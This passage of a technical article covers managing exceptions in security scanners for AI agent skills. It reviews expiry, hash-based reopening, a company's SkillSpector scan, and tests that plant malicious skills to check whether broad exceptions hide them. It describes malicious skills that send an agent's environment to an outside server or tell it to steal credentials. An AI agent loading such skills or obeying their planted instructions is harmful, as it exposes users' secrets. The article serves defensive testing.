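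Some programming languages can check whether a suppression is still needed. In TypeScript, the comment `@ts-expect-error` hides an error on the next line, and the compiler reports an error if there is nothing to hide. Rust's `expect` attribute works similarly for a named warning, but if that warning doesn't occur, the compiler issues a different warning, which stops the build only in projects that treat warnings as errors. The TypeScript comment hides any error on the next line, whatever its type, so a new error can replace the old one unnoticed. An exception for an add-on could state that it expects exactly one finding, and the scan could fail if the exception hides any other number.

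At least one scanner for skills and MCP servers, Signal Sentinel's *SignalSentinel.Scanner 2.5.1*, already warns when an exception has expired or matches nothing in the current scan. Exceptions can become unnecessary when a scanner's rules change. According to the release notes, the developers narrowed several rules after a review of 65 skills in production produced 584 findings and no actual vulnerability. A skill's documentation can now mention a `.env` file, where programs often keep their secrets, without triggering the credential rule, so any exception that a team wrote for such a mention no longer has any effect.

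### Why deleting an unused exception is safer than keeping it

An unused exception saves no work because it has no finding to hide. If the team deletes it and the finding comes back, somebody spends perhaps 20 minutes reviewing the finding again. If the team keeps it, the exception may later hide a finding that nobody has reviewed.

Java's designers have to be more careful about calling a suppression unnecessary than a team does about deleting an exception. They consider a wrong warning much worse than a missed one, because a developer might be warned both for keeping a suppression and for removing it, and could then never build without warnings. A team that wrongly deletes an exception only has to review the finding again.

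When the team deletes an exception, it should move the record to an archive that the scanner doesn't read. If the finding returns, the reviewer can repeat the recorded check instead of starting again.

Commands that clean up a baseline can delete entries that are still needed or accept new findings. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes a command that deletes stored entries missing from a report. It needs the full report, which includes hidden warnings. If someone gives it the ordinary report, it empties the baseline. In securescan's *Suppression*, the refresh command replaces the old list with the current findings. This removes repaired findings but also accepts any new ones, so a team should review new findings before refreshing.

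Removing unused exceptions would have prevented at most six of the 59 unintended suppressions in the Python study, because the other 53 were hiding warnings the whole time. It would also leave the weather skill's exception in place, since that exception hides the harmless finding about the forecast key on every scan.

### End dates and reopening on change

A team can have exceptions reopen when the accepted text changes, when a date arrives, or both. PVS-Studio's baseline stores hashes of the flagged line and the lines directly above and below it, along with the file name, the rule and the message. Editing any of the three lines reopens the exception, but moving them together to another place in the file doesn't. The baseline would miss the change to the address in the weather script, because the address is 27 lines above the flagged request.

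| Event | Reopening on change | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the text that the hash covers | Shows the finding at the next scan | Shows it when the date arrives |
| The team gives the agent a payment key | Misses it | Prompts a review that may notice |
| The reviewer was wrong from the start | Misses it | Prompts a review that may notice |
| The person responsible leaves | Misses it | Brings up the question of a successor |
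| Nothing relevant happens | Costs nothing | Costs a review |

End dates come too late to stop a quick attack. If a reviewer had allowlisted the publisher in the Paperclip campaign on 5 July, when the copied skills were still clean, a 90-day exception would have lasted until 3 October. Even a 30-day exception would have lasted until 4 August, by which time skills.sh had removed the skills. An exception tied to a hash of the package would have reopened at the first scan of the malicious update.

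When exceptions have end dates, the amount of review work depends on the number of exceptions, even if nothing changes. A team with 400 exceptions that each last 90 days has about 133 reviews a month, or 44 hours of work at 20 minutes each. If the exceptions last a year, it has about 33 reviews a month, or 11 hours.

Many scanners let users set an end date for an exception, but few set one by default. FOSSA's *Time Based Ignore Rules* describes a software dependency scanner in which the default end date is "Never". If the user sets a date, FOSSA removes the rule the day after it, and the issues become visible again. Google's *Configuration* describes an optional end date in its dependency checker, OSV-Scanner. The date is also optional in AgentShield, which prints a warning once the date has passed and stops hiding the finding, which can then fail the scan.

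Snyk's *Ignore* documents a safer default. An ignored issue comes back after 30 days unless the user sets another date, and a permanent exception needs a date such as 9999-01-01. The default doesn't apply to the broader exceptions for files and folders, which stay excluded indefinitely. Snyk also honours an exception indefinitely if its date is in the wrong format. A team can test its own scanner by setting one exception to expire yesterday, giving another a malformed date, and checking whether both findings return.

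Reviewers can start to renew exceptions as automatically as they approve permission prompts. By the third renewal, a reviewer has seen the same finding and the same reason for accepting it three times, and nothing bad has happened.

A renewal review should therefore cover what a hash can't detect. If the files haven't changed, the reviewer doesn't need to read them again and instead checks which secrets the agent can now reach, whether anyone still uses the add-on, and who is responsible for it. These questions take less than 20 minutes and are harder to answer from memory. The team should also forbid bulk renewal and allow only one renewal for a postponed repair, because a repair postponed twice probably won't happen. The test with imitation attacks described earlier also works for renewal requests.

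### When the record falls behind the scan

A review covers only the scan that the reviewers read. The maintainers of the research skills library mentioned earlier publish their scan reports and a triage document that records their judgement of the findings. According to *Scientific Agent Skills*, the triage covers a scan from 27 July 2026, while the report published with the library's 29 August release came from a scan on 24 August.

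| | Scan covered by the triage | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 154 | 163 |
| Findings | 817 | 988 |
| Critical findings | 33 | 34 |

The triage upheld no critical findings, but the maintainers point out that this result applies to the 33 older critical findings and that nobody has yet judged the rest of the later report. At least 171 findings in that report have no recorded judgement, and the number is higher if some of the 817 older findings no longer appear in it. A reader who sees the triage beside the later report could easily assume that the triage covers every finding.

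The nine additional skills may account for a disproportionate share of the increase, because 449 of the 988 findings concern pairs or groups of skills. Adding one skill can therefore create findings about skills reviewed long ago. The library also publishes a new release about every three days, far more often than anyone could write a full triage by hand.

The maintainers scan the library weekly, but the scanner reuses its old findings for skills that haven't changed. A full scan runs when the scanner or its model changes, and at least every 30 days. Until the next full scan, an exception for an unchanged skill still looks useful, even if the scanner would no longer raise the finding.

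### One small company's scan

A team can avoid this gap by having a program compare each scan with the list of reviewed findings. Workloft, a company that runs a fleet of AI agents, does this every night and sends an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how the company built the list. They ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 units: their own skills, four installed plugins, skills and commands they hadn't installed from a plugin catalogue, and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 High or Critical findings and judged 269 false, 7 accurate, and none malicious. Three of the accurate findings concerned agent settings that the company keeps broad on purpose. The other four were in two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly.

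They set aside another 5,174 High findings without reviewing them. All came from one rule that fired on every outside package bundled with two of the plugins. This is in effect the broadest exception in their register, because it hides about 19 times as many findings as they reviewed.

They also planted ten malicious skills they had written. Their gate, which stops an installation if any finding is High or Critical, blocked nine. It missed a JavaScript file that sends the agent's environment to an outside server, because SkillSpector rated it only Medium. SkillSpector's own score-based recommendation would have let four of the ten through.

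Ten plants are a small sample, and the 95% interval for nine out of ten is 60% to 98%. The plants were also fairly easy to detect. Alfred and Bob note that the scanner caught a plain-English request to steal data only because the text mentioned a `.env` file. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector's rules caught 52% of malicious skills when the score decided the verdict.

The gate would also block 41 of the 107 harmless units (38%). In September the company found that SkillSpector advised against installing 15 of its 53 skills, nearly all of them official plugins, and Churchill (2026) concluded in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that nobody should let the scanner block automatically. Six weeks later the company did let it block, on the understanding that a person has to look at anything it blocks.

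### A test plan

The first test is to scan with every exception switched off. SecureScan has one option that ignores comments, configuration entries and the baseline. Signal Sentinel shows the grade an add-on would get without its exceptions, which is a useful warning but doesn't replace reading the findings. If a scanner has no such option, the team can scan copies of its add-ons with an empty exception file and all suppression comments removed.

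The team compares a scan run with exceptions turned off to an ordinary one, using the same add-on versions, rules and model for both. It has to compare the findings as well as the verdicts, and it matches each hidden finding to the exception that hides it. It then needs to review any hidden findings that no record mentions, starting with the most severe.

The second test is to plant a bad change beside each type of exception, such as those that match a publisher or a single line. The team works on copies that no agent can load. Each change should trigger the rule that the exception suppresses, since an attacker would target that rule. One change adds a malicious line to the accepted file, another adds it to a different file in the same add-on, and a third alters something the accepted passage depends on.

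The team scans each planted change twice, first without exceptions and then with them. If the scanner misses the change even without exceptions, the miss counts against the scanner's recall. If the scanner catches the change only without exceptions, an exception is too broad. One such case is enough to reject the match key, because most matching follows fixed rules and will fail the same way next time. Measuring recall takes many more planted changes.

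The team also tracks four measures over time:

- The unused share is the share of exceptions that hid nothing in any of three full scans.
- Findings per exception is the number of hidden findings divided by the number of exceptions in use. The team should compute it separately for each class, since a few broad exceptions can disappear in an average.
- Age is the time since somebody last checked the evidence. A renewal without a check doesn't reset it.
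- The reversal rate is the share of exceptions that a second reviewer would refuse. This reviewer sees the finding and the add-on but not the first reviewer's reason.

### A register of 400 exceptions

Suppose that a team with 400 exceptions runs these tests and gets the following invented results.

| What the exception matches | Exceptions | Unused | Findings hidden | Hidden findings nobody reviewed |
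|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, file and flagged line | 240 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| Rule and folder | 110 | 40 | 210 | 80 |
| Add-on name | 30 | 6 | 240 | 180 |
| Publisher | 20 | 4 | 320 | 280 |
| Total | 400 | 110 | 950 | 540 |

The team archives the 110 unused exceptions, which make up 27.5% of the register, and keeps the other 290. Those 290 hide an average of about 3.3 findings each, but the averages by class are 1, 3, 10 and 20. The 40 remaining exceptions for names and publishers hide 460 of the 540 findings that nobody reviewed.

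Reading all 540 exceptions would take 180 hours, so the team starts with the 90 rated High or Critical, which take 30 hours. It finds that 85 are harmless and 5 need repairs. It finds no attack, as expected from the base rate, but this doesn't prove the exceptions are safe.

The team then plants six bad changes beside exceptions of each class.

| What the exception matches | Blocked without exceptions | Still blocked with them |
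|---|---|---|
| Rule, file and flagged line | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Rule and folder | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Add-on name | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Publisher | 5 of 6 | 0 |

The scanner catches 22 of the 24 changes without the exceptions and only 5 with them. The change that gets past an exact-line exception alters an address elsewhere in the script, so the team extends the hash to cover that line.

Finally, a second reviewer judges 60 of the 250 remaining exceptions that match a rule and would refuse 6 of them. The reversal rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%, so between 12 and 50 of the 250 are probably unsound. Five of the six reversals are among the 25 sampled exceptions that are more than a year old, and one is among the 35 newer ones. The team therefore rechecks the rest of the old exceptions first and shortens the time before exceptions expire to less than a year.

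### Results that should stop the use of the scanner as a gate

A scanner used as a gate lets an add-on through without human review if the scan is clean. If the team stops using it as a gate, the scanner still runs and points reviewers to suspicious files, but a clean scan no longer permits installation. Churchill objected to automatic blocking because it would stop harmless skills. When exceptions are poor, the greater danger is that the scanner lets harmful add-ons through. The limits below are judgements, since no study has tested where to set them.

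The gate should no longer be used for a class of exceptions as soon as one planted change gets through that the scanner would have blocked without the exception. In the example, this applies to every add-on covered by a folder, name or publisher exception. The gate can stay in place for add-ons whose only exceptions match exact lines, once the hash covers the address and the test passes.

The gate should stop for all add-ons if the scanner, with every exception switched off, misses more than half of a set of known malicious skills, because better exceptions can't fix a scanner that misses so many. The set should come from public collections, since malicious skills that a team plants itself may be as easy to detect as Workloft's. If a second review finds that an exception hid a real attack, the gate should also stop until the team has rechecked every exception of the same class and every one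 that the same person granted.

Too many blocks can also make a gate useless. If the team installs or updates 200 skills a month and the scanner blocks 38% of them, as at Workloft, reviewers need 26 hours to read about 77 blocks. If they have only ten hours, they will approve most of the blocked skills without reading the findings. A low stop rate in the test with imitation attacks is a sign of this problem. The team then has to correct the noisiest rules or install fewer add-ons before it can rely on the gate again.

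The team can continue even if a large share of its exceptions are unused, since it can archive them in an afternoon. It can also continue with a high share of false findings, as long as reviewers have time to read them and still catch the planted ones.
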